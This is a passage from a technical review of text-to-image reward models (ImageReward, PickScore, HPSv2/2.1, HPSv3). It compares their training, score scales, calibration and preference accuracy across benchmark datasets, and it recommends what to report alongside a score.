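| BLIP | 63.07 | 63.18 | 64.71 | 65.14 |
| CLIP | – | – | 61.87 | 62.98 |

With BLIP, increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised accuracy by about 2 points. The three doublings added 0.11, 1.53 and 0.43 points. Each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.6 points if the 6,399 test comparisons were independent, but the error is probably larger because many comparisons come from the same ranking. The overall rise is plausible, but the results are too imprecise to show whether the benefit of more data was levelling off at 8,000 prompts.

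BLIP beat CLIP by 2.16 points on the full data, and BLIP with 1,000 prompts did about as well as CLIP with 8,000. Xu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that BLIP's developers improved its pretraining data by "bootstrapping", in which one model writes new captions for web images and another filters out bad ones. The other is BLIP's use of cross-attention.

Their baselines favour the first explanation. They also tested both backbones without preference training, by taking the cosine between separately encoded text and image vectors. BLIP scored 57.8% and CLIP 54.8%, even though BLIP has no cross-attention between the prompt and the image when used this way. BLIP therefore led before cross-attention could contribute, and its lead was slightly larger than after training.

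This comparison also doesn't show that BLIP is better than the CLIP used in PickScore and HPSv2, because Xu and colleagues don't say which size of CLIP they trained. On ImageReward's test set, Wu and colleagues report 57.1% for ViT-H/14 before preference training, while Xu and colleagues found 54.8% for CLIP, which suggests that Xu and colleagues used a different and probably smaller version. After training on HPD v2, ViT-H/14 reached 65.7%, slightly more than ImageReward itself, so a CLIP backbone with enough suitable data can evidently match BLIP on this measure. Xu and colleagues expected a larger and stronger backbone to help further, and HPSv3 later used one, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL.

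### What the PickScore experiments showed

Kirstain and colleagues weighted each comparison in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs in the dataset. If one prompt has 50 comparisons and another has one, each of the 50 gets a fiftieth of the single comparison's weight, so the two prompts count about equally over training.

This weighting largely answers Wu and colleagues' criticism of the repeated prompts. By their count, prompts that occur more than 50 times make up only 4.7% of Pick-a-Pic's distinct prompts but account for 34.9% of its comparisons. The weighting reduces these prompts' share of the training signal to roughly 4.7%. However, it also makes a single careless choice on a rare prompt count as much as 50 choices on a popular one. Kirstain and colleagues don't report a run without the weighting, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

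They did test a different loss. In this version, the preferred image competes not only with the other image in its comparison but with every image in the batch, much as in CLIP's original training. Researchers call the extra images in-batch negatives. The predicted probability for image 1 becomes

q₁ = e^s₁ / (the sum of e^s over all images in the batch),

where s is each image's score for the same prompt. A batch of 128 comparisons contains 256 images, so there are up to 254 extra competitors. This is cheap with CLIP because the model has already encoded all of the images separately.

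Kirstain and colleagues hoped that this would preserve CLIP's general abilities without reducing accuracy much, but accuracy on the Pick-a-Pic test set was 65.2%, compared with 70.5% with the usual loss. The original CLIP scored 60.8%, so the extra images removed more than half of the improvement from preference training. The test set has only 500 examples, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, but the 5.3-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

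The extra images probably hurt because most of them show unrelated subjects. CLIP is already good at telling a cat on a sofa from a spaceship, and more training on this does little to help the model predict which of two cat pictures people prefer.

The usual training loss only compares images made for the same prompt. All three models can still give an image of a spaceship a low score for the prompt "two cats on a blue sofa", mostly because of what their backbones learned in pretraining.

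### What the HPSv2 experiments showed

Wu and colleagues varied how many of each encoder's final layers they trained. They measured accuracy on the HPD v2 test set.

| Image layers trained | Accuracy | Text layers trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.37% | 0 | 82.89% |
| 5 | 82.30% | 6 | 83.01% |
| 10 | 82.73% | 9 | 83.15% |
| 20 (chosen) | 83.27% | 11 (chosen) | 83.27% |
| 30 | 83.14% | 22 | 83.07% |

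Training the image encoder raised accuracy by 4.9 points, and training only its last five layers achieved 3.9 points of that gain. Training the text encoder as well added only 0.38 points.

The text encoder can learn a good deal about preferences. With the image encoder frozen, the trained model scored more than 13 points above the original ViT-H/14's 65.1% on this test, apparently by changing the text vectors alone.

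This is possible because the text vector determines which features of an image raise its score. Suppose that training adds the same vector w to the text vector of every prompt. Leaving aside the rescaling to length 1, an image with vector v then gains

T × (w · v),

whatever the prompt is. If w points towards features of sharp, attractive pictures, every such picture gets a bonus. The original CLIP's image vectors do contain information of this kind. LAION's aesthetic predictor, which relies on such vectors alone, scored 76.8% on the same test. Much of the 13-point gain may therefore reflect a general preference for good-looking images, although Wu and colleagues didn't test this directly.

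Wu and colleagues chose HPSv2's training settings by searching for the highest accuracy on the HPD v2 test set, then reported accuracy on that same set. The reported 83.3% is probably a little too high as an estimate for new prompts of the same kind, because some of it may be luck with those 400 prompts. Choosing the settings on a separate validation set would have avoided this problem.

The bias is probably small. Accuracy stayed between 82.93% and 83.27% across learning rates from 0.000002 to 0.0000075, so choosing the best of these settings could add only a few tenths of a point. But such small differences also give little support for training exactly 20 image layers and 11 text layers. Training 16 text layers gave 83.29%, slightly more than the chosen setting.

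### The shared backbone of PickScore and HPSv2

PickScore and HPSv2 both start from the CLIP ViT-H/14 model that the OpenCLIP project trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images. Wu and colleagues built HPSv2 from this model. The code in PickScore's model card loads the same model's processor, and *ReNO* (2024), which used both scores to improve generated images, also describes them as using the same ViT-H/14.

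HPSv2 and PickScore both start from the same CLIP model, so they may share blind spots, meaning faults that neither score reflects. HPSv2 keeps the first 12 image layers unchanged from the original CLIP. PickScore's training may have changed all the layers, but it was short and used a small learning rate. If the original CLIP gives almost the same vector to a hand with five fingers and a hand with six, both reward models start out unable to tell them apart. They could learn the difference only from comparisons in which it affected people's choices, and most choices probably depend on something more obvious.

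This is inferred from how the models are built and has not been measured. The inference is strongest for the input limits, since neither model can use detail lost at 224 pixels or words beyond the 77th token. The rest could be tested directly by taking image pairs on which people clearly agree and counting how often PickScore and HPSv2 are both wrong. If the inference is right, they should share more errors than PickScore and ImageReward do, after adjusting for each model's error rate.

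Some evidence shows that a shared backbone doesn't make the scores interchangeable. When Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro with HPSv2 as the reward, the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores rose, but PickScore showed no consistent upward trend.

Despite that result, PickScore and HPSv2 may be insensitive to the same structural errors, even if they learned different preferences from their data. The generator's images also developed distorted objects and duplicated limbs, and the fact that PickScore didn't rise is only weak evidence that it penalises such faults. Agreement between PickScore and HPSv2 is therefore probably weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and ImageReward, which also matters when combining them in an ensemble. ImageReward isn't fully independent either, because it has the same 224-pixel input and shares DiffusionDB with HPSv2 as a source of prompts.

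## What the scores mean and how their scales differ

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 score images on different scales, and the scale can also depend on the code that computes the score. EvalScope's *Text-to-Image Evaluation*, the documentation of a toolkit for testing generators, gives an example in which each model scored the same ten sample images. The averages were 0.2071 for PickScore, 0.2626 for HPSv2, 0.238 for HPSv2.1 and −0.238 for ImageReward. None of these is a percentage or a mark out of 1, and HPSv2's higher average doesn't mean a more favourable rating.

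### Native ranges

| Score | Usual form | Lower example | Higher example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Around 0, often negative | CogView 2: −1.24 | Openjourney: 0.26 |
| PickScore without temperature | About 0.2 | The ten sample images: 0.207 | Stable Diffusion XL, five prompts: 0.226 |
| PickScore with temperature | About 20 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium: 21.7 | The same generator trained on PickScore: 23.4 |
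| HPSv2 × 100 | 23 to 28 | GLIDE: 23.55 | Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0: 27.86 |
| HPSv2.1 × 100 | 14 to 32 | GLIDE: 14.51 | SDXL Refiner 0.9: 31.34 |

The ImageReward examples are averages that Xu and colleagues computed from 1,000 images per generator. ImageReward scores have no fixed limits. EvalScope gives their typical range as −3 to 1, but the upper end is now too low. A fine-tuned generator averages 1.36 in Wizwand's table of published results, *Human Preference Alignment on DrawBench Held-out (test)*.

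An HPSv2 score is a cosine similarity, so in theory it can range from −1 to 1. Wu and colleagues publish it multiplied by 100, but scoring code often returns the cosine itself. The benchmark averages for 22 generators in Wu and colleagues' code repository span only 4.31 points on the × 100 scale. Written as cosines with two decimals, 14 of the 22 averages would be either 0.27 or 0.28, so two decimals are too few to tell most of these generators apart.

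PickScore's definition includes the temperature, but some programs leave it out, so the same image can score about 0.2 or about 20. Both versions rank images in the same order.

The code in the *Model Card for PickScore v1* returns a third kind of number. It passes the scores of all the supplied images through a softmax, which turns them into shares that add up to 1. For example, *PickScore v1*, a port of the model to another type of processor, includes a test with three simple program-drawn pictures and the prompt "a photo of a mountain at sunset". Their scores are 19.83, 18.96 and 16.28, which the softmax turns into 69%, 29% and 2%. If the third picture is left out, the first one's share rises to 71%, though its score hasn't changed. A single image supplied alone always gets exactly 1, however bad it is. To score images one at a time, users need to take the number before the softmax.

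### ImageReward's zero point

Xu's code computes the published score from the network's raw output as

ImageReward = (raw output − 0.16717) / 1.03334.

Xu and colleagues describe the result as roughly following a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The two constants are presumably the mean and standard deviation of the raw outputs on some reference set of images. A score of zero would then mean that an image is about average for that set, not that it falls on the boundary between images people like and images they dislike.

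The reference images must have come from generators of early 2023 or before, and newer generators score well above their average. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium averaged 0.87 before any preference training. A positive score therefore no longer indicates an unusually good picture.

Xu and colleagues provide a plug-in for a popular Stable Diffusion interface. It discards images that score below a limit the user sets. This works for a batch of images made from one prompt. Across many prompts, the same limit would discard more images for some prompts than for others, partly because training does not determine the overall level of scores for each prompt. Keeping the few highest-scoring images for each prompt avoids this.

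### From a score difference to a probability

All three models were trained with a loss that treats score differences as log-odds of preference. Recovering those log-odds from published scores requires undoing any rescaling applied after the loss.

For ImageReward, the loss uses the raw output. Subtracting the same constant from two scores doesn't affect their difference, so only the division matters:

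log-odds = 1.03334 × (ImageReward₁ − ImageReward₂).

For a difference of 1 between published scores, the correction raises the predicted chance that the higher-scoring image wins only slightly, from 73.1% to 73.8%. Xu and colleagues give scores for four example pictures of an ocean with clouds and birds: 0.58, 0.27, −1.41 and −2.03. The model predicts that people would choose the first over the second 58% of the time, and over the fourth 94%.

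For PickScore and HPSv2, the loss uses the cosine multiplied by the temperature T, so

log-odds = T × (cosine₁ − cosine₂).

PickScores of about 20 already include T, the scale factor learned in training, so their differences can be read directly as log-odds. Published HPSv2 scores of about 27 are instead multiplied by a factor of 100 chosen for presentation. Unless T is 100, a difference between two of them has to be multiplied by T/100 to give log-odds.

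The temperatures stored in the PickScore and HPSv2 checkpoints are probably both close to 100. Radford and colleagues capped the temperature at 100 when they trained the original CLIP, and OpenCLIP uses the same cap. Both reward models start from the same CLIP model, whose temperature probably finished at or near that cap.

Preference training could hardly have changed the temperature. A CLIP checkpoint stores the temperature's logarithm, and with Adam, the usual optimiser, each training step changes a stored number by at most roughly the learning rate. PickScore's 4,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003 could change the logarithm by at most about 0.012, or about 1.2% of the temperature. The limit for HPSv2 is almost the same. PickScores are about 0.2 without the temperature and about 20 with it, which also fits this estimate. Anyone who needs the exact value can load the checkpoint and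 print `logit_scale.exp()`, the expression used in the model card's code.

Now take the HPSv2 animation scores of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, which are 27.26 and 27.48. If T is 100, the difference of 0.22 gives

1 / (1 + e^−0.22) = 0.555,

or about a 55% chance that people prefer an image from Stable Diffusion 2.0. If T were 50, the chance would be 53%. A gap that looks tiny next to a score of 27 is thus a small but real predicted advantage, and a gap of 1 point would be a large one. Percentage changes in the score are meaningless. Going from 27.26 to 27.48 is an "improvement of 0.8%" only because of where the scale happens to start.

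### HPSv2 and HPSv2.1

In 2024, Wu and colleagues released HPSv2.1, which they trained on what they describe as higher-quality datasets. They warn that its scores can't be compared directly with those of HPSv2. Their repository lists scores from both versions for the same generators, and the table below gives some of them.

| Generator | HPSv2, animation | HPSv2, average | HPSv2.1, animation | HPSv2.1, average |
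|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Refiner 0.9 | 28.45 | 27.80 | 33.26 | 31.34 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 28.24 | 27.86 | 30.87 | 29.73 |
| Openjourney | 27.85 | 27.45 | 28.37 | 27.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 27.48 | 27.17 | 27.09 | 26.38 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 27.26 | 26.95 | 26.03 | 25.35 |
| CogView2 | 26.50 | 26.47 | 23.64 | 23.64 |
| GLIDE | 23.34 | 23.55 | 13.90 | 14.51 |

The generators' average scores span 16.83 points under HPSv2.1, nearly four times the range under HPSv2. Good generators score higher than they did under HPSv2, weak ones score lower, and those in the upper middle score about the same. Openjourney averages 27.48 under HPSv2.1 and MajicMix Realistic averages 27.48 under HPSv2, so readers can't tell from a score alone which version produced it.

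No simple formula converts between HPSv2 and HPSv2.1 scores. Between GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 1.4, each HPSv2 point corresponds to about 3.2 HPSv2.1 points, but between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL Refiner it corresponds to about 7. Both versions rank the bottom 15 generators in the same order and differ only in the order of the top seven, whose HPSv2 scores span just 0.38 points. Dreamlike Photoreal, for example, falls from first place in HPSv2 to fifth in HPSv2.1.

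HPSv2.1's scores are spread four times as widely as HPSv2's, but its accuracy on the HPD v2 test set is only slightly higher, at 84.1% compared with 83.3%. The wider spread could be due to more consistent human choices in the training data, because the loss favours large score differences when people rarely disagree, but Wu and colleagues give too little detail about the new data to check this.

Users can easily run the wrong version by accident, because the repository's example for scoring single images requests version 2.1, but its function for evaluating a whole generator defaults to version 2. Papers that report only "HPSv2" may have used either version. *HPSv3* scores are on yet another scale, and that model outputs both a mean and an uncertainty for each image.

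### Whether the probabilities are right

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. For example, among pairs where it gives the higher-scoring image a 70% chance of being preferred, people should choose that image about 70% of the time. Training encourages calibration on the training data, but the model may not be calibrated for other people, prompts or generators.

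High preference accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model's predicted probabilities are well calibrated, because accuracy depends only on which image scores higher. Doubling every score would leave the accuracy unchanged but make every prediction more confident.

The two versions of HPSv2 can't both be well calibrated on the benchmark's images. On animation prompts, the scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 differ by 0.22 points under HPSv2 and by 1.06 under HPSv2.1. If the temperature is 100 in both versions, HPSv2 predicts a 55% win rate and HPSv2.1 predicts 74%.

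Large score differences are particularly doubtful. SDXL Refiner and GLIDE are 19.36 points apart on animation prompts under HPSv2.1. Taken literally, a gap of that size between two images means that people would choose the lower-scoring one about once in 250 million comparisons. People misclick far more often than that. It is safer to read any difference above 4 or 5 as meaning that nearly everyone would agree, and to ignore its exact size.

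Kirstain and colleagues had to account for differences in scale when they compared models on data with ties. They counted a model's prediction as a tie if its two probabilities differed by less than a threshold, and they chose the best threshold for each model on validation data. A threshold of 0.1, for example, treats log-odds differences below about 0.2 as ties. A single threshold for all models would have penalised those whose scores were too bunched together or too spread out, even if they ranked the images well.

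Users can correct a reward model's confidence in a similar way. They collect new comparisons from the people and generators they care about, and fit one multiplier a in

P(image 1 wins) = sigmoid(a × log-odds).

Suppose a score difference of 1 should give a 73% win rate, but people choose the higher-scoring image only 62% of the time. The log-odds of 62% are 0.49, so the multiplier a is about 0.49 and every score difference should count about half as much. With 400 comparisons, the measured win rate would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. This correction changes the predicted probabilities but can't fix a wrong ranking.

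### What averages hide

The 55% figure for Stable Diffusion 2.0 is also weak because it is computed from the difference between two average scores. Averaging the win probabilities of individual comparisons would generally give a different number.

Suppose that generator A scores 0.8 lower than generator B on four out of five prompts and 4.3 higher on the fifth. Its average advantage is

0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × 4.3 = 0.22,

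the same as in the Stable Diffusion example. But A has a 31% chance of winning on most prompts and a 98.7% chance on the rest, so its expected win rate is

0.8 × 0.310 + 0.2 × 0.987 = 0.445.

Generator A can have a higher average score than generator B and still lose most comparisons if B is usually better but sometimes fails badly. Which generator is preferable depends on how much those failures matter, and neither the average score nor the win rate measures that. To estimate a win rate, one should convert the score difference for each prompt into a probability, then average the probabilities.

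An average over several kinds of prompt also depends on the mix of prompts. Dreamlike Photoreal has the highest HPSv2 average because it leads SDXL Refiner by 0.53 points on photos, but SDXL Refiner scores higher on animation, concept art and paintings. Someone who only makes illustrations would choose SDXL Refiner.

Xu and colleagues looked at the spread of scores within each generator. They rescaled ImageReward and CLIP scores to run from 0 to 1 and found that the middle half of the ImageReward scores covered a much wider range than the middle half of the CLIP scores. They take this as a sign that ImageReward distinguishes better between individual images. But noise can also spread scores out, so only a comparison with human choices can show whether the extra spread is useful.

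### Prompts, settings and noise

Scores for different prompts are not comparable, even for the same image. In the test from *PickScore v1*, the clean picture scores 17.32 for "a photo of a house in a forest" and 17.73 for "digital art of a spaceship in orbit". The higher score for the second prompt doesn't mean that the picture looks more like a spaceship than a house.

The same problem affects averages over different prompt sets. In the results of Xu and colleagues, DALL·E 2 averages 0.21 on prompts from real users and 0.54 on COCO captions, while Openjourney falls from 0.26 to −0.05. The two generators swap order, so changing the prompt set does not simply shift every score by the same amount. Some of the change may come from the settings, because the images for COCO captions were all reduced to 256 × 256 pixels and the guidance scale was tuned for them.

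Published scores for the same generator also vary. The Wizwand table lists two average PickScores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 21.79 and 22.40, apparently because they come from different prompt sets. The model's ImageReward score is 0.82 in the same table, 0.92 in Wizwand's *Human Preference Alignment Evaluation*, and 87 in Wizwand's *Human Preference Alignment on PickScore (Comprehensive Metrics)*, which is evidently 0.87 multiplied by 100. The tables don't give enough detail to explain these differences. Researchers who test a new method should therefore score the baseline themselves, with the same prompts and code, instead of copying its score from another paper.

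Even with everything else fixed, an average over a small prompt set is noisy. The HPSv2 benchmark has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of its four styles. To compute error bars, Wu and colleagues split each style into ten groups of 80 prompts, averaged the scores in each group and took the standard deviation of the ten averages. The error bars therefore show how much an average over 80 prompts would vary. The standard deviation of an average over all 800 prompts is smaller by a factor of about √10, or 3.2.

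They also report larger spreads on DrawBench, a popular set of 200 varied prompts. They don't explain how they grouped those prompts, so the two kinds of error bar can't be compared exactly. But averages over fewer prompts are noisier anyway. If the scores vary equally from prompt to prompt, the random error of an average over 200 prompts is twice that of an average over 800 and four times that over 3,200.

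Two generators can differ in quality even if their error bars overlap. Part of the spread arises because some prompts get higher scores than others from every generator, and this part cancels when both generators use the same prompts. The relevant quantity is the standard deviation of the per-prompt score differences. The table shows what happens to a 0.22-point lead if that standard deviation is 1 point, an illustrative value.

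| Prompts | Standard error of the difference | 0.22-point lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.035 | 6.2 |
| 200 | 0.071 | 3.1 |
| 80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The lead would be very unlikely to be due to chance with 800 prompts, but it would be meaningless with only the five in EvalScope's demonstration. Adding prompts reduces only this random error and doesn't correct a reward model's systematic bias towards one generator's style.

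### What to report with a score

A reader can interpret or reproduce a published score only if the report states:

- the exact reward model and version, such as HPSv2 or HPSv2.1
- whether the number is a bare cosine, a cosine multiplied by 100 or by the temperature, a softmax share or a standardised score
- the prompt set, the number of prompts and the number of images per prompt
- the generator's version, guidance scale, number of denoising steps, resolution and seeds
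- whether the user kept every image or only the best of several
- the baseline's score from the same run, with the standard error of the difference across prompts
- whether anyone used the same reward model to train the generator or select its images.

HPSv2 scores need at least four decimals as cosines, or two after multiplication by 100. A percentage improvement should never replace the scores themselves.

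## How well each model predicts human choices

Preference accuracy is the share of human comparisons in which a reward model gives the higher score to the image the person chose. The table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, on comparisons from its own dataset and from the other datasets. In 2023, Wu and colleagues reported the results for the ImageReward and HPD v2 test sets, and Kirstain and colleagues reported those for Pick-a-Pic. HPSv2 came out shortly after Kirstain and colleagues' paper, so its Pick-a-Pic figure comes from *HPSv3*, published two years later.

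| Model | ImageReward test set | HPD v2 test set | Pick-a-Pic test set (scored with ties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 56.8 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, no preference training | 57.1 | 65.1 | 60.8 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 57.4 | 76.8 | 56.8 |
| HPS v1 | 61.2 | 77.6 | 66.7 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 74.0 | 61.1 |
| PickScore | 62.9 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 63.8 |

### The advantage of familiar data

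PickScore has the highest accuracy on its own test set, Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv2 has the highest on its own, HPD v2. ImageReward is second on its own test set, but HPSv2 leads by only 0.6 points, about one standard error, so the two are effectively tied. PickScore is ahead of ImageReward by 9.4 points on Pick-a-Pic and 5.8 on HPD v2, but 2.2 points behind on the ImageReward set.

HPSv2 may do well on ImageReward's test set because the two datasets are alike. Both use prompts from DiffusionDB, and the paid workers for both were told to rank a well-made image above a distorted one that matched the prompt more closely. On Pick-a-Pic, HPSv2 scores 2.9 points lower than HPS v1, which was trained on about a thirtieth as many choices. HPS v1's training choices came from Discord users judging images for their own prompts, much as Pick-a-Pic's users did. The gap is uncertain because the test has only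 500 examples, but it is consistent with models doing better on choices collected in a similar way to their training data.

The models in the table also differ in backbone and training recipe. *HPSv3* removes most of these differences by training the same backbone, Qwen2-VL-7B, separately on each dataset. Qwen2-VL-7B is a language model with seven billion parameters that also takes images as input.

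| Training data | ImageReward test set | HPD v2 test set | Pick-a-Pic test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 65.5 | 80.5 | 64.4 |
| HPD v2 | 62.6 | 82.3 | 64.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0 | 80.2 | 70.6 |

Each version does best on the test set that matches its training data, by 1.8 to 6.2 points, so a reward model's accuracy on its own test set is a poor guide to its accuracy for other people and prompts. A good starting point for choosing between these models is the dataset whose raters most resemble the intended users.

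### Why the percentages cannot be compared

On each model's own test set, HPSv2 scores 83.3%, PickScore 70.5% and ImageReward 65.1%. The three tests differ in their scoring rules and in the difficulty of their comparisons, so these figures don't show which model predicts human choices best.

On Pick-a-Pic, about 14% of the test examples are ties, and a model that names a winner on one of them still gets half a point. Suppose that PickScore always named a winner and was right on a share a of the untied examples. Its score would be

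0.86 × a + 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.86a + 0.07.

A score of 70.5% would then require PickScore to be right on about 74% of untied pairs. This is roughly an upper limit, because Kirstain and colleagues chose the tie threshold that scored best on validation data, and one option was never to predict a tie. PickScore's accuracy on untied pairs could therefore be a few points higher than the published 70.5%, and only that accuracy would be comparable with the results of the other two tests.

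HPD v2's comparisons are easier. Wu and colleagues report that their workers agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing GLIDE with Stable Diffusion 2.0, but only 62% to 66% of the time when comparing any two of CogView2, DALL·E 2 and the two versions of Stable Diffusion. ImageReward's annotators agreed at about the same rate, 65.3%. Only 6 of the 36 generator pairings in HPD v2's test set are between those four generators. Every other pairing includes at least one of five generators that are mostly much weaker, and many of these comparisons have an obvious winner.

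The aesthetic predictor, which doesn't take the prompt as input, beats ImageReward on HPD v2 but does no better than guessing on Pick-a-Pic. A model can evidently get much of HPD v2's test right by choosing the better-looking picture.

Differences in testing code can also produce small gaps. PickScore's accuracy on the ImageReward test set is 62.9% in Wu and colleagues' table and 61.6% in *HPSv3*, although both papers used the published model and test set. When two models' results come from different papers, a one-point lead is not good evidence that one model is better.

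### The limit set by human disagreement

Based on how often ImageReward's annotators agreed with each other, the best possible accuracy in predicting one annotator's choices is between 65.3% and 77.7%. ImageReward's accuracy of 65.1% was already close to the lower end of that range.

Later models score only slightly higher than ImageReward on its own test set. In *HPSv3*'s comparison, MPS, a CLIP-based model from 2024, scores highest at 67.5%, and HPSv3 reaches 66.8%. Qwen2-VL-7B trained on ImageRewardDB alone scores 65.5%, only 0.4 points more than ImageReward, which uses the much smaller BLIP. Most of the remaining errors may therefore be on comparisons where people would disagree, although a limitation shared by all these models would produce the same pattern.

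For HPD v2, the same calculation gives a range of 78.1% to 87.5%, based on single-person agreement of 78.1% and assuming that the test counts each worker's choice separately. HPSv2 is in the middle of that range. Wu and colleagues also found that single workers agreed with the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. HPSv2 does better than one worker predicting another, but not quite as well as one worker predicting the group.

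### What "superhuman" means for PickScore

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance superhuman because it scored 70.5% on their test, while human judges scored 68.0%. The judges were outsiders who had to guess what the user had in mind. PickScore has no information about the user's intent either, but it was trained on more than half a million choices by users of the app, from which it learned what they tend to pick.

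The result means that PickScore may predict an unknown user's choice better than another person can. It doesn't mean that PickScore judges the images better than the person who wrote the prompt, since the test treats that person's choice as correct. Kirstain and colleagues make the same distinction, but the word "superhuman" in their abstract is easy to misread.

Even the narrower claim is uncertain, because a lead of 2.5 points on such a small test could be chance. The paper gives ±0.142 for PickScore, but that figure measures only the variation between three training runs.

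### Ranking generators

Many users of these scores want to rank generators rather than single images, which is easier because averaging over many prompts reduces random errors. Suppose people prefer generator A to generator B, and a reward model scores A's image higher on 55% of prompts, independently each time. Over 1,000 prompts, A would score higher on most of them more than 99% of the time. But averaging doesn't remove a systematic bias toward one generator's style.

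Kirstain and colleagues tested how closely reward models' ratings of image generators match users' ratings, using about 14,000 user choices across 45 generator settings (four generators at various guidance scales). They computed Elo ratings from the users' choices. These ratings rise after a win and fall after a loss, by more when the result is unexpected. They then recomputed the ratings using each reward model's predictions in place of the users' choices, and correlated the two sets. *HPSv3* reports a similar test on 11 generators, using rank correlation with human preferences.

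| Model | 45 settings, Pick-a-Pic users | 11 generators, *HPSv3* |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.313 | 0.30 |
| Aesthetic predictor | – | 0.76 |
| ImageReward | 0.492 | 0.77 |
| HPS v1 | 0.670 | – |
| PickScore | 0.790 | 0.81 |
| HPSv2 | – | 0.87 |
| HPSv3 | – | 0.94 |

In both studies, the researchers' own model comes first. Xu and colleagues got a similar result with six generators, which ImageReward ranked in the same order as the human judges, who were the researchers themselves. PickScore had an advantage in the 45-setting test because it had learned from the same users and generators.

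ImageReward's correlation is much lower for the 45 settings than for the 11 generators, probably because many of the 45 differ only in guidance scale. The 11 range from Stable Diffusion 2.0 to far better generators such as FLUX.1-dev. A high correlation across generators of very different quality doesn't show that a score can distinguish between two of similar quality. For example, HPSv2 gave identical scores to three of the better generators in the *HPSv3* test.

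All of these models are still a better choice than FID, the standard metric in 2023. FID compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real photographs and doesn't use the prompts. When Kirstain and colleagues ranked nine generator settings on photo captions, the correlation with human judgments was 0.917 for PickScore's win rates and −0.900 for FID's. They suspect the negative correlation comes from high guidance scales, which produce vivid pictures that people like but that look less like the photographs.

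### HPSv3: newer images and a larger backbone

By 2025, generators had improved so much that the older datasets no longer covered their output. HPSv3's dataset, HPDv3, has 1.17 million comparisons and includes recent generators such as FLUX.1-dev, Kolors and Stable Diffusion 3. It also includes about 58,000 high-quality photographs. A vision-language model wrote captions for the photographs, and generators made competing images from those captions. Another 332,000 images came from Midjourney users, whose selections served as labels.

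For the rest of HPDv3, between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair. To qualify, they had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. HPSv3 was trained only on pairs whose result had a confidence above 95%, a much stricter standard than in the 2023 training sets, where each label came from a single judgment.

HPSv3 was trained on about 1.5 million pairs, including 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageRewardDB and 250,000 from HPD v2, so tests on these older datasets don't show how well it performs on unfamiliar data. Its Qwen2-VL-7B backbone processes the prompt and image together, at 448 × 448 pixels instead of 224 × 224, and a small network turns the result into a score.

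The loss is also new. HPSv3 gives each image a normal distribution of possible scores, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and averages the usual win probability over both distributions. A standard approximation is

P(image 1 wins) ≈ sigmoid((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(1 + π(σ₁² + σ₂²)/8)).

If the means differ by 2 and both σ are zero, the model predicts an 88% chance that a person will choose the higher-scoring image. If both σ are 2, the predicted chance is only 73%. The loss when the person chooses the other image then falls from 2.13 to 1.30, so a careless label affects training less, but the loss for a correct prediction rises from 0.13 to 0.32. Training therefore favors high uncertainty only where the labels are hard to predict.

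This loss raised accuracy on HPDv3's test set only from 76.3% to 76.9%. Four results on the same test set show that the combination of backbone and data mattered far more.

| Backbone | Older data | HPSv3's training data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 65.3 (HPSv2) | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.6 (HPD v2 alone) | 76.9 |

Accuracy rose by more than 10 points only when the larger backbone was trained on the new data. The new data did not help CLIP, and the larger backbone gained little from the old data. The training recipe was designed for another backbone and may have hurt the CLIP version, but the effect can't have been large, because that version reached 82.3% on HPD v2, a point below HPSv2.

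Switching to a vision-language model doesn't guarantee better accuracy either. A version with the two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL reached 66.3% on HPDv3 but did worse than CLIP on all three older test sets. It scored 57.9% on ImageReward's test set, compared with CLIP's 62.4%, and trailed by only 0.3 points on Pick-a-Pic.

HPSv3's published score of 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic, which would beat PickScore, is doubtful. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the released model with Kirstain and colleagues' scoring procedure and got 65.1%. Leaving out ties would raise that to at most about 68%, so a different treatment of ties can't explain the whole gap. The other Pick-a-Pic figures in *HPSv3*, such as HPSv2's 63.8%, may have the same problem. Until someone explains the difference, it is safer to assume that PickScore is still the better predictor of Pick-a-Pic users' choices.

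Part of HPSv3's lead on HPDv3 also comes from the test data's similarity to its training data. GenAI-Bench is a more neutral test, made from votes on GenAI Arena, an open platform for comparing generators. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on it of 71.0% for HPSv3, 70.0% for PickScore, 67.6% for HPSv2 and 63.4% for ImageReward. HPSv3's lead over PickScore shrinks from 11.3 points on HPDv3 to one point on GenAI-Bench.

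### Reward models of 2026

HPSv3 has become a common automatic metric. For example, *Cosmos 3* (2026) used it alongside an aesthetic predictor and a public vote to evaluate a new generator. Several newer models match or exceed HPSv3's accuracy. The table lists the percentage accuracy of some of these models and of the older ones.

| Model | Backbone | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 58.6 | 63.4 |
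| HPSv2 | CLIP | 65.3 | 67.6 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 65.6 | 70.0 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.9 | 71.0 |
| DiNa-LRM, three noise levels | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 74.9 | 69.0 |
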